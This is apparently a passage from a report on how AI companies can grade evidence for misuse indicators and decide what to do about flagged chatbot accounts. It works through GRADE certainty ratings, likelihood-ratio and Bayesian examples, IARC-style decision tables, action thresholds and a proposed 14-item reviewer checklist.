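Isak and Dressman's test of Magnet, the detector that tracks what a user has gathered across sessions, included both attacks and harmless conversations, so it would start at moderate. It would lose a level because the researchers invented the attacks. Starting a collection of dangerous cases at low is more generous than GRADE, under which such collections almost always end up at very low. The extra level lets a grader rate the FBI's careful study of 63 shooters' files above a couple of news stories.

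An assessor then lowers the grade by one level for each serious problem, to a minimum of "very low". The study may have measured a stand-in for harm, such as a company's risk score, or studied people unlike those the claim covers. The sample may be too small. Good sources may disagree, or the only source may have a stake in the answer. A large separation can raise the grade by one level, but only if nothing has already lowered it.

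Schünemann and colleagues recommend that two people grade the evidence independently and then settle their differences. Written reasons for each grade make it possible to settle them. Stelling and colleagues set a good example in their review of company safety frameworks, in which they scored 780 combinations of company and criterion. For each one, they published the score, quotations from the company's document, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that objects to a score can point to the step it thinks is wrong.

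A grade describes the evidence for an indicator, not the urgency of a case. If a user says he has bought a gun and is on his way to his old school, a reviewer should act at once, even though the published evidence for that combination of signs is poor.

### Two reports from one company

A company's second report usually adds less evidence than an independent one would. The same detection system selects the accounts, the same team interprets them, and the same managers decide what to publish. If the detection system misses quiet attackers, they will be absent from both reports.

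The loss can be expressed as a number. Suppose that n reports are equally good and that r is the correlation between their errors. Together they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports. If r is 0, two reports count as two. If r is 0.8, they count as 2/1.8, or about 1.1, and five reports count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. No number of reports with that correlation would ever be worth more than 1.25 independent ones. Nobody knows the real value of r for AI companies, so an assessor can't use the formula to calculate a grade, but it shows how little repetition may add.

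Selective publication can also distort the evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 trials of antidepressants registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of those. They left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the published trials would have seen apparently positive results in 48 of 51, or 94%, although the agency considered only 51% of all the registered trials positive. AI companies also choose which cases of misuse to describe, and no agency keeps a register of the rest.

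Two reports from different organisations may not be independent either. The Decoder and Mint both summarised reporting by the Wall Street Journal, so when they agree, an assessor still has only one source. But a second report from the same company can add a lot if its evidence comes from elsewhere, such as the victims' own computer logs.

### Mixed results, no studies and negative results

An assessor who writes "uncertain" both when studies have mixed results and when no studies exist hides what work is needed next. In the first case somebody should find out what differed between the studies, and in the second somebody has to collect the data.

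Negative results can also be graded. The diabetes drug phenformin caused a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so doctors suspected that the related drug metformin did too. Very large studies then failed to find the problem, even though doctors were watching for it and likely to over-report it. Schünemann and colleagues suggest that this could count as moderate or even high-certainty evidence that metformin does not cause the build-up at normal doses. No misuse indicator seems to have evidence of that quality against it.

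When results conflict, *Core GRADE 3* (2025) recommends checking whether an explanation that researchers proposed beforehand can account for the difference. An explanation is more credible if it was one of only a few, if it predicted the direction of the difference, and if the comparison took place within a single trial. If the explanation is credible, reviewers grade each group of results separately.

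The biology uplift trials only partly pass this test. Their results most likely disagree because one trial tested computer work and the other tested laboratory work, but the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing separate trials with different participants. A trial that gave the same people both kinds of task would provide better evidence. The two results still deserve separate grades because they concern different questions.

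### Twelve indicators graded

The grades below are this report's own judgements, made using the procedure above, and no outside body has reviewed them. For the first nine indicators, the graded claim is that a user who shows the sign is more likely to cause serious harm than other users under review. The last three indicators concern models, and the table gives the claim for each.

| Indicator | Main evidence | Agreement between sources | Grade |
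|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent to hurt someone | 56% of 63 shooters had leaked an intent to commit violence; no harmless comparison | One careful study | Low |
| Named target | Attackers' files and a few leaked chatbot cases | Mixed | Very low |
| Steps to obtain means | Most attackers planned ahead, but planning is only a stand-in for getting a weapon | Studies agree about planning | Very low |
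| Return after a ban | Anecdotes | Nothing to compare | No studies |
| Late-stage intrusion | 54 of 832 banned accounts, with a higher average risk score | One company | Very low |
| AI orchestration | One extreme spying campaign and some later cases | One company, mixed | Very low |
| Technical skill | Weak correlation with the rest of the risk score (0.28) | One company | Very low |
| Number of techniques | Weak correlation with the risk score (0.27) | One company | Very low |
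| Unexplained purpose in dual-use biology | Five research projects whose purpose nobody has established | Nothing to compare | No studies |
| Knowledge-test scores: a high score means the model would help a novice in the laboratory | Models with expert-level scores gave no clear benefit in one trial | Mixed | Very low |
| Computer-based uplift trial: models help novices solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) | One trial | Moderate |
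| Laboratory uplift trials: models help novices do the physical work | 1.42 times the success on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | Two trials, neither conclusive | Low |

No indicator is graded high, and the claim with the best grade is about models, which researchers can experiment on. They can't ethically arrange for users to plan murders, but they could follow up flagged accounts. Until somebody does, the grades for account-level indicators are unlikely to rise much.

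A very low grade means that the true separation could be much larger or smaller than the studies suggest, so an indicator with that grade may still be useful. Steps to obtain means may well be the best violence indicator in the table, and it has a lower grade than stated intent only because the available figures are about planning in general.

The evidence for stated intent keeps its starting level because the FBI study looked at real attacks and the bureau had no product to defend. The shooters made most of their statements to other people rather than a chatbot, which could count as indirectness, but the researchers also counted private journals, which are fairly similar to chats. A reader who finds that comparison weak would lower the grade to very low.

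The laboratory evidence starts at high and loses two levels, one for imprecision, because the interval includes both a loss and a large gain, and one for indirectness, because the participants used 2025 models in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

### A moderate grade: the computer-based uplift trial

The claim is that mid-2025 models make novices more accurate at biology problems that can be solved on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' trial had a control group, so the evidence starts with a grade of high.

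Imprecision is not a serious problem. The trial had only 57 participants, but even the lower bound of the interval, 2.63, is a large effect. Bias is more of a concern because participants knew whether they had a model, and those without one may have become discouraged during the longer tasks. But discouragement alone probably would not produce a fourfold difference, so the risk of bias does not lower the rating by a level.

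The evidence drops one level, to moderate, for indirectness. The participants were novices at the tasks, but most had scientific backgrounds and some had experience testing AI models. A reader might take "novice" to mean someone with no scientific training, and such a person might get much less out of the same models.

A second trial with ordinary members of the public would be a better reason to restore the lost level than the size of the effect. A large effect makes it less likely that the result is an illusion, but it is little evidence that a different group of people would show it too.

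The grade would also fall if someone cited the trial for a different claim, that models help novices make biological weapons. The trial's tasks are a distant stand-in for making a weapon. This is very serious indirectness, and it would lower the grade two more levels, to very low certainty.

### A very low grade: late-stage intrusion

The claim is that, among users under review for hacking, those who move from one compromised computer to others are more likely to cause serious harm. Guru and colleagues' study had no harmless group for comparison, so the evidence starts with a grade of low.

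The outcome was Anthropic's own risk score, which is a stand-in for harm, and lateral movement may itself have added points to that score. Either problem is enough to lower the grade to very low. Anthropic's stake in its own scoring system would be another reason to lower the grade, but very low is already the lowest.

A sensible objection to this grade is that breaking into a stranger's network is already a crime, so it may seem absurd to demand studies showing that it is a bad sign. GRADE allows for something similar. Guyatt and colleagues accept a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy as high-certainty evidence about how often the procedure perforates the bowel, even though the study had no control group, because bowels very rarely perforate by themselves.

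Security professionals move through networks with permission as part of their job, so the exception for behaviour that harmless users almost never show does not apply here. The objection is right about unauthorised intrusion, but a reviewer reading prompts sees the technique and may not be able to tell whether the network's owner agreed to its use.

Data on Anthropic's verified security professionals would show how much this matters. About 6.5% of the banned accounts showed lateral movement. For a likelihood ratio of at least 5, the share among harmless accounts would have to be no more than

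6.5% / 5 = 1.3%,

or 13 accounts in every 1,000. If the true figure among professionals were 10%, the sign would be more common among them than among the banned users, and a reviewer would have to look for evidence of permission instead.

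## Combining indicators that disagree

An evidence grade shows how far to trust one indicator, but a reviewer has to reach a single conclusion about an account that may show several. For example, a user might name a real school and describe an attack on it, but also have written detective stories with the chatbot for months. There are six common ways to combine such conflicting indicators.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
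|---|---|---|---|
| Adding points | Each indicator earns a set number of points | Reviewers with the same facts get the same total | The points may be arbitrary |
| Equal weights | Every indicator counts the same | It needs no data on how much each one matters | One decisive fact counts no more than a trivial one |
| Likelihood ratios | Each indicator multiplies the odds of danger | The result is a probability | Overlapping indicators distort it |
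| Bayesian network | A diagram records which facts influence which | It can handle overlap and missing facts | It needs a great many numbers |
| Decision table | A written rule gives the conclusion for each combination | It settles conflicts in advance | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Structured judgement | An assessor rates a fixed list, then explains a conclusion | It leaves room for unusual cases | Two assessors may disagree |

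### Points and equal weights

ARiES, Anthropic's risk score for accounts used in hacking, adds up the points assigned to each sign of misuse. Choosing those points seems to be the hard part of designing such a score, since it isn't obvious why one sign should earn 12 and another 8.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that the exact weights often matter little. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that make its total fit past outcomes as closely as possible, while an "improper" one uses weights set another way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. Dawes found that even improper models beat experts' intuition at predicting numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, a model of marital happiness that subtracts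 how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued.

Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's method of choosing predictors that each have some validity, putting them on a common scale, and adding them up. The result is likely to predict new cases about as well as a formula with weights that were ideal for the original sample. Those weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which have a larger effect when the sample is small. AI companies have few confirmed attackers to learn from, so equal weights are a reasonable choice for deciding which accounts to read first.

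Checklists that count signs are a poor choice for deciding what to do about one account. The count isn't a probability, and it gives "I am outside the school with a gun" the same weight as an interest in past attackers. Topics with more questions also count for more, so a list with five questions about weapons and one about intent gives weapons five times the influence, even if nobody meant it to.

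### Likelihood ratios, step by step

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, and one below 1 lowers them. The numbers in the following case are invented.

Suppose that 2% of flagged accounts are dangerous, which gives starting odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. In one flagged account, the user names a real school, which has a likelihood ratio of 5, and describes an attack in detail, which has a ratio of 4. The user has also written unrelated fiction for months, which has a ratio of 0.5 because harmless users do this twice as often as dangerous ones. The reviewer multiplies the starting odds by all three ratios.

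| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account was flagged | | 1 to 49 | 1/50 = 2% |
| Names a real school | 1 × 5 | 5 to 49 | 5/54 = 9% |
| Describes an attack | 5 × 4 | 20 to 49 | 20/69 = 29% |
| Months of unrelated fiction | 20 × 0.5 | 10 to 49 | 10/59 = 17% |

The account is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as the average flagged account, but it is still probably harmless.

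Now suppose the reviewer opens the conversation and finds that the name and the attack both come from one short story set at the school. They report the same underlying fact, so only the 5 counts:

1 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the odds are 2.5 to 49 and the probability is 2.5/51.5, or about 5%.

Counting the story twice more than tripled the estimate.

A points system can give the same answers if each point stands for a doubling of the odds. A ratio of 4 is then worth 2 points, a ratio of 5 about 2.3, and a ratio of 0.5 −1. The total is 3.3 points, which multiplies the odds by about 10, as before. Many checklists have no negative points, so on them the months of fiction could not have lowered the score.

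### When indicators overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if the indicators are independent within each group. Among harmless accounts, for example, those that name a school must be no more likely than the rest to describe an attack. Real indicators often overlap partly. The general rule is

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B among accounts that already show A.

Suppose 80% of dangerous accounts that name a school also describe an attack, as do 40% of harmless accounts that name one. The description then has a ratio of 80/40, or 2, instead of 4. The final odds are 5 to 49, or about 9%, between the two earlier answers.

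Two signs can also be stronger evidence together than expected from their separate ratios, as with the plan to alter a virus and the military setting in Anthropic's first biology case.

Reviewers will rarely have figures for how much two signs overlap, but they can ask whether an innocent explanation for one would also explain the other. If the school's name came from a story, the attack probably did too, but if the user also bought a gun last week, the purchase would still need explaining.

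The answer also depends on how accurate the ratios are. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the 17% could be anything from 2.5% to 62%. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but nobody has published reliable ratios for misuse accounts, so reviewers should use a calculation like this to check their judgement rather than replace it. A reviewer who feels 80% sure but calculates 17% should work out which fact accounts for the difference.

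### A Bayesian network for phishing

A Bayesian network accounts for overlap by recording where each fact comes from. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the ones it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In the school case, "wrote a story set there" would point to both the name and the attack, so the network would not count the story twice.

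*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when an AI model's contribution to hacking becomes intolerable. Companies currently tend to set yes-or-no limits on what a model can do. A network could instead estimate how likely a harm is, given the model, the attackers and the defences, and could be updated as any of these changed.

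Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They divide AI's effect into more convincing text, better targeting and automation. They also look at changes in the volume of attacks. The last node in their example network is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and earlier nodes include the AI's command of language and the company's email filter.

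The following smaller version, with invented numbers, shows how one works. Suppose 60% of phishing emails are convincing. The filter lets through 20% of the convincing ones and 5% of the crude ones, and employees open 30% of the convincing emails that arrive and 10% of the crude ones. The probability that an employee opens a given phishing email is

(0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.036 + 0.002 = 3.8%.

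If a better model makes 90% of the emails convincing, the chance that an email is opened rises from 3.8% to about 5.5%. If the company then halves the share of convincing emails that its filter lets through, the chance falls to about 2.8%, lower than before the better model appeared. The network can also be used to reason backwards from an outcome. In the original case, an opened email has a 95% chance (0.036/0.038) of having been convincing.

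Jackson and colleagues' network is illustrative and does not measure risk. They would take its numbers from published studies, industry reports, tests of AI models and expert judgement, and they collect some candidate figures. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on messages from an automated system, about the same share as for messages written by human experts, while 12% clicked on traditional attacks. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 274,681 five years earlier.

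Neither figure can be used in the network without adjustment. A click rate from an experiment doesn't show how many messages a company's filter would have stopped. The five-year rise began well before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of it. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that there is no standard method yet for turning test results into probabilities. They also want researchers to test whether a network given earlier data would have predicted later incidents, such as the GTG-1002 spying campaign.

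Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did fill in the numbers, for nine types of attack that range from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each type, they estimate

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every essential step does, so a small improvement at each step can raise the overall chance of success a lot. An attack with five independent steps succeeds 33% of the time if each step has an 80% chance, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out an attacker's efforts to avoid detection because the success rates of the other steps already reflect them, and including them would count their effect twice.

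Murray and colleagues based their estimates for a world without AI on historical data and case studies, and an expert reviewed each risk model. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would change one type of attack. For the other eight types, the researchers asked language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The language models predicted less total risk than the humans did, and the gap widened as the tasks in the AI tests got harder. The results suggested that the AI of the time increased the risk for seven of the nine types, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

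Expert estimates can also overlap, because experts influence each other. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop of nine experts, two of whom left after the first hour. They worked in two groups, and each group converged on its own line of reasoning during discussion, so the results should probably count as closer to two independent opinions than to seven. Experts should therefore write down an estimate before any discussion.

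### How IARC settles conflicts between kinds of evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has to weigh evidence that can't be combined with a single formula. For example, a chemical may cause tumours in rats while studies of factory workers are too small to show anything. IARC (2019) sets out rules for such cases, and a 2026 paper for IARC's governing council still refers to them as the agency's method.

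A group of scientists first grades three kinds of evidence on whether a substance causes cancer, each separately. For evidence of cancer in humans and in animals, the main grades are sufficient, limited and inadequate, with another for evidence that suggests the substance doesn't cause cancer. Evidence about how the substance might cause cancer in the body is graded strong, limited or inadequate. A published table then assigns each combination of grades to one of four groups. Sufficient evidence in humans puts a substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", whatever the other evidence shows.

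The table is most useful when the human evidence is inadequate but the animal evidence is sufficient. The mechanism then decides the result.

| Evidence about the mechanism | Overall group |
|---|---|
| Strong, from people exposed to the substance | 1: carcinogenic |
| Strong, from human cells or tissues | 2A: probably carcinogenic |
| Strong from other experiments only, or limited or inadequate | 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
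| Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3: not classifiable |

When studies in rats suggest that a substance causes cancer but studies of exposed workers are uninformative, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) asks whether there is reason to think the effect would also occur in people, rather than averaging the two sets of results.

The groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so two substances in Group 1 can differ greatly in how many cancers they cause. A substance can change groups as evidence accumulates. AIHA's *IARC* (2025) reports that acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, moved from Group 2B to Group 1 after IARC found that it causes lung cancer. The scientists may depart from the table in exceptional cases if they clearly explain why. When they disagree, they may publish the alternative views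 and how much support each had.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies and so has an obvious stake in the results, criticises the programme for questionable handling of evidence about mechanisms, a lack of independent peer review and conflicts of interest. It also objects to the removal of Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". This objection has some merit, because Group 3 now holds both substances that nobody has studied properly and substances that look harmless after careful study. IARC says that Group 3 is not a finding of safety and lets the scientists add a sentence about well-studied substances with no sign of carcinogenic activity, but a reader who sees only the group number will miss that sentence.

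A similar table could help with evidence about AI models. Confirmed attacks would replace human studies, controlled trials with harmless tasks would replace animal studies, and evidence about why people succeeded or failed would replace evidence about mechanisms. The biology uplift trials conflict, with large gains on computer tasks but no clear gain in the laboratory. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Rodriguez and colleagues traced much of the laboratory failure to bad advice that newer models no longer give. The laboratory trial is therefore less reassuring, much as IARC discounts a rat tumour when the mechanism behind it doesn't exist in people.

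Decision tables work less well for individual accounts. Three kinds of evidence with three grades each give 27 combinations, but ten indicators that can each be present, absent or unknown give 59,049. A company would have to group its indicators into a few categories, such as intent, means and concealment, before writing a rule for each combination.

### Competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of favouring one explanation early and then noticing only what supports it. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.

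| Evidence | Planning an attack | Writing fiction | Testing the chatbot's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several violent scenes | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Twelve chapters with the same characters | Unusual | Consistent | Unusual |
| A question about who is on duty at a real school this Friday | Consistent | Unusual | Unusual |

The violent scenes are the most striking item in the file, but they don't help the reviewer choose between the three explanations, because all three predict them about equally well (the likelihood ratio between any two is close to 1). The question about Friday does distinguish between the explanations, so a reviewer should spend time on it. Heuer advises trying to reject explanations and favouring the one with the least evidence against it, because a false explanation can be consistent with a lot of evidence.

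Experiments have given the method little support. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate at estimating probabilities. In a 2019 paper that seems to draw on the same 50 analysts, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that the trained analysts often skipped steps and that the method might increase inconsistency and error. These were small experiments on artificial problems, so they don't rule out a benefit in real cases, where the hardest part may be coming up with an explanation nobody had considered.

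In the 2018 experiment, the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. An AI company could do the same with two or three reviewers who read a file separately. The table of explanations is still an easy way to find out what to ask next, but reviewers shouldn't turn it into a score. Marks like "consistent" don't show how strongly the evidence favours one explanation, and the table doesn't account for how common each explanation is, even though far more people write violent fiction than plan attacks.

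### Rules for hard cases

**Missing information should not lower the estimate.** Suppose 40% of dangerous users and 10% of harmless ones mention having a weapon. If the reviewer has read everything and found no mention, the likelihood ratio is 60/90, or about 0.67. If the reviewer couldn't see the relevant conversations, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. Recording "unknown" as "no" would lower the 17% in the school case to 12% without any evidence. If the user deliberately hid the information, that is itself an indicator.

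**A weakly supported indicator can prompt an inquiry but should not decide a case alone.** A reviewer can check this by removing the indicator and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the next step is to look for other evidence. Most of the account-level indicators in this report have low or very low grades, so a rule that ignored them all would leave reviewers with almost nothing. Several weak indicators can together justify action if they come from separate facts.

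**A single item may override the rest only if the company named it in advance.** One candidate is a user who says he is armed and on his way to a named place. If that statement has a ratio of 1,000, it raises the 2% to 95%, and the rest of the file hardly matters, since the months of fiction would lower the figure only to 91%. Naming these items in advance matters because almost any detail can seem decisive to a tired reviewer who is already alarmed. Reviewers will eventually meet an emergency that the list doesn't cover. One way to handle it, based on IARC's exception, is to let a senior reviewer depart from the rules with written reasons, and then consider whether to add the item to the list.

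### How sure to be before acting

The probability that justifies an action depends on what the action does. Let p be the probability that the user is dangerous, B the harm that acting would prevent if he is, and C the harm that acting would do if he isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The threshold for acting falls as the possible harm grows, because B, the harm that acting would prevent, grows with it. The threshold rises with the harm a mistaken action would do. B is usually much smaller than the whole harm, since a banned user may just switch to another chatbot. For example, if an attack would do 1,000 units of harm (an invented figure), B would usually be well below 1,000.

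| Action | Harm if the user is harmless (C) | Harm prevented if dangerous (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second reviewer to read the file | 1 | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | 1/51 = 2% |
| Ban the account | 10 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 10/110 = 9% |
| Refer the user to the police | 100 | 40% of 1,000 = 400 | 100/500 = 20% |

The school account justifies a ban but not a referral at 17%, and only a second reading at 5%. The ban therefore depends on whether the name and the attack came from the same story, which the reviewer can find out by reading the conversation.

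If the feared attack were ten times as harmful, B for a referral would rise to 4,000 and the threshold would fall to 100/4,100, or about 2.4%. The company would then refer the user at either estimate. If the harm stayed at 1,000 but the police were likely to send armed officers, C might be 500, and the threshold would rise to 500/900, or about 56%.

The formula becomes unreliable when the possible harm is enormous. If a million units of harm are at stake, it sets the threshold for a police referral at about one chance in 4,000, and no reviewer can estimate probabilities that finely. In such cases it makes more sense to choose an action that does little harm if mistaken, such as withholding an answer, than to take a drastic step on very weak evidence. Anthropic's broad biology safeguards fit this reasoning, because a wrongly blocked scientist suffers much less than someone wrongly reported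 to the police.

The formula also goes wrong if a company counts only the harm to itself, as the banks that file too many reports do. An unnecessary police visit harms the user far more than the company, so C has to include the harm to the user. Jackson and colleagues point out that deciding how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics. The same is true of deciding how many families it is acceptable to frighten to prevent one attack. If a company published the values it uses for B and C, outsiders could dispute them.

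## A checklist and a case worked through it

Reviewers need a checklist short enough to fill in for every flagged account. The 14-item checklist below was written for this report, based on the published material. Nobody has tried it on real accounts, so it hasn't been validated.

The reviewer rates each item as present, partly present, absent or not known, then rates its relevance to this account as low, moderate or high. "Absent" means the reviewer looked in the right place and found nothing. "Not known" means nobody could look or the evidence was inconclusive. The reviewer does not add the ratings up into a score.

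### The checklist

| Intent | Present | Partly | Absent | Not known | Grade | Look for next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated intent.** Has the user expressed a wish to hurt someone? | A plain statement about real people | Could be a joke, a story or anger | None in the full history | Part of the history is missing | Low | The messages just before and after |
| **Named target.** Has the user picked out a real person, place or system? | One that exists and that the user could reach | A type of place, or a real one inside a story | None in the full history | The user writes in code or leaves names out | Very low | A link between the user and the target |
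| **Hidden purpose.** Is the user disguising what the work is for? | A false account of it, or an instruction to disguise it | Vague, or hidden from some readers only | A stated purpose that fits the work | The purpose never came up | No studies | An ordinary reason, such as trade secrecy |
| **Evasion.** Has the user got round a ban or a block? | A new account after a ban, or repeated attempts to beat refusals | One reworded request, or a shared reseller account | No earlier ban, and the user accepts refusals | Nobody can trace earlier accounts | No studies | Who did it, the user or a reseller |

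Comparing what a user tells different audiences is a good way to rate Hidden purpose. Anthropic describes a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to write to suppliers on behalf of an unnamed research organisation. In briefings for a director, the same buyer openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. Each request for a price or a supplier looked ordinary, and investigators saw the contradiction only when they read the emails and briefings together.

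| Capability | Present | Partly | Absent | Not known | Grade | Look for next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill.** Could the user do the dangerous part? | Has done similar work | Knows the field but not that part | Makes basic mistakes | Has written too little to judge | Very low | Whether the skill fits the claimed job |
| **Means.** Does the user have the materials, equipment or access? | Has them | Is asking about prices or suppliers | Says they are out of reach | Says nothing about life outside the chat | Very low | Purchases, photographs, laboratory data |
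| **Action.** Has the user gone from planning to doing? | Test results, or commands run on a stranger's network | Related work, or practice on the user's own equipment | Reading and planning only | The work happens outside the chat | Very low | Permission from the network's owner or the laboratory |

A chat log can contain evidence of action even when the user never states an aim. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The members hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. They then test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why it had failed.

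| The model's contribution | Present | Partly | Absent | Not known | Grade | Look for next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing piece.** Has the model supplied something the user needed and lacked? | A working answer to a problem that had stopped the user | Faster or tidier work that the user could do anyway | Refusals or common knowledge | Nobody qualified has read the answers | No studies | What the user did with the answer |
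| **Whole project.** Do answers from separate sessions add up to a harmful project? | Most of the parts | Some of the parts | One part or none | Sessions are missing, or the user also has other chatbots | Very low | The parts still missing |

In its investigations, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. The checklist item "Missing piece" is mainly about depth, because a user who only works faster with the model could have done the same work without it. The grade for "Whole project" is based on the test of Magnet, the detector that tracks what a user has gathered across sessions. That evidence already lost one level because the test used invented attacks, and it loses another because the researchers were testing their own detector.

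| Possible harm | Present | Partly | Absent | Not known | Grade | Look for next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity.** Could the worst plausible outcome be a catastrophe? | Many deaths, or harm that spreads by itself | Death or serious injury for a few people | Limited or reversible harm | No specialist has looked | Not graded | A specialist's opinion |
| **Timing.** Could it happen within days? | A real date, or signs that it is under way | Weeks away | Months of work remain | No clue either way | No studies | A sudden change in behaviour |

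Severity affects how cautious the company should be if a user is dangerous. It has no grade because it is not evidence that the user is dangerous.

| Signs of a harmless purpose | Present | Partly | Absent | Not known | Grade | Look for next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full explanation.** Does one ordinary purpose account for every worrying finding? | All of them | Some of them | None, or the purpose turns out to be false | Nobody has looked for one | No studies | The finding it explains worst |
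| **Outside confirmation.** Has someone else confirmed who the user is and what the work is? | Both | One of the two, or an unverified link to an employer | The claim is false | Nobody has checked | No studies | Contact details that did not come from the user |
| **Matching activity.** Does the rest of the account fit that purpose? | Weeks of related work | Some related work | It contradicts the purpose | The account is too new | No studies | Other accounts held by the same person |

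For these three items, "present" is reassuring, but an account that looks ordinary can still conceal something. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Another user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic believes he was associated with a Chinese one. These cases are unusual, so they don't show how often this happens.

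The checklist leaves out two indicators graded earlier, the number of hacking techniques and AI orchestration. The number of techniques is only weakly associated with risk in the data from Guru and colleagues, and orchestration is becoming common among attackers of every kind. Technical skill is also a weak sign, but the checklist keeps it because a reviewer has to know whether the user could carry out the harm.

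### Why the checklist looks like this

The checklist has fourteen items, while SOFIT, the insider-threat system, has more than 300. A long list suits software better than a person with a queue of accounts to review, and it increases the risk of counting one fact several times. Dawes's work on simple models suggests that a handful of relevant predictors can provide most of the predictive accuracy, although he did not test this on attacks.

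The anchors describe things a reviewer can point to in a file. Two reviewers are more likely to agree about whether someone uploaded a map than about whether he seems obsessed. Similarly, the two raters in the small test of TRAP-18 agreed more about recent behaviour than about lasting characteristics.

A reviewer must rate all three signs of a harmless purpose before recording a conclusion, even if the rating is "not known". The checklist requires this because he opens a file after software has flagged it, so he starts with a reason to suspect the user and none to trust him. No research directly supports these three items, which is worrying because reviewers will use them to clear people.

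The separate ratings for presence and relevance come from the HCR-20. Almost every professional virologist has the skill to do something dangerous, so a form that recorded only presence would make the whole profession look suspicious.

A second person then rates the account without seeing the first set of ratings. This makes one careless reading less likely to decide the case, and the raters' disagreements show which parts of the file need another look. For the same reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, recommends that developers publish how closely human graders agreed.

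Finally, the raters write a paragraph explaining the decision and naming the fact that would change it. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, and a reviewer can check a written reason much more easily than a general feeling that the account looked bad.

The checklist has no total score because nobody has the data to decide how many points an item like "Hidden purpose" should get, and equal points would treat trivial and serious findings alike. The best research on risk assessment, by Viljoen and colleagues, does support total scores, so a total would be worth trying if a company collected enough confirmed cases to set the points.

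### Four outcomes

The four outcomes are to close the case, watch the account, restrict or ban it, or refer the user to an authority. The reviewer reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits. In the table, "not present" means partly present, absent or not known.

| Outcome | Findings it requires |
|---|---|
| Refer, urgent danger to life | Timing present, Severity at least partly present, and either Stated intent at least partly present or Action present. Full explanation not present |
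| Refer, severe but slower threat | Severity present, Means or Action present, and either Stated intent or Hidden purpose present with high relevance. Full explanation absent |
| Ban | Any item in the Intent group present with high relevance. Full explanation not present |
| Restrict | Severity present, and Missing piece or Whole project at least partly present. Outside confirmation not present |
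| Close | Full explanation present, with no highly relevant finding left over |
| Watch | Anything else |

These rules cover dangerous misuse, but a company may also ban someone for breaking its terms, as Anthropic does with users in unsupported regions. It can ban people without knowing who they are. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company works out who is behind harmful activity only "where the evidence allows", and it bans the accounts involved.

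A restriction can mean blocking one kind of help or pausing the account, as OpenAI plans to do with users who seem fixated on violence. If the user is a teenager, someone at home may also need to know. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for pauses too.

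Watching needs a time limit, or it becomes indefinite surveillance of someone nobody could make a case against. The reviewer writes down what he is waiting to learn and sets a date no more than 30 days away. If two such periods pass with nothing new, he closes the case. The 30-day limit is a suggestion and is not based on research.

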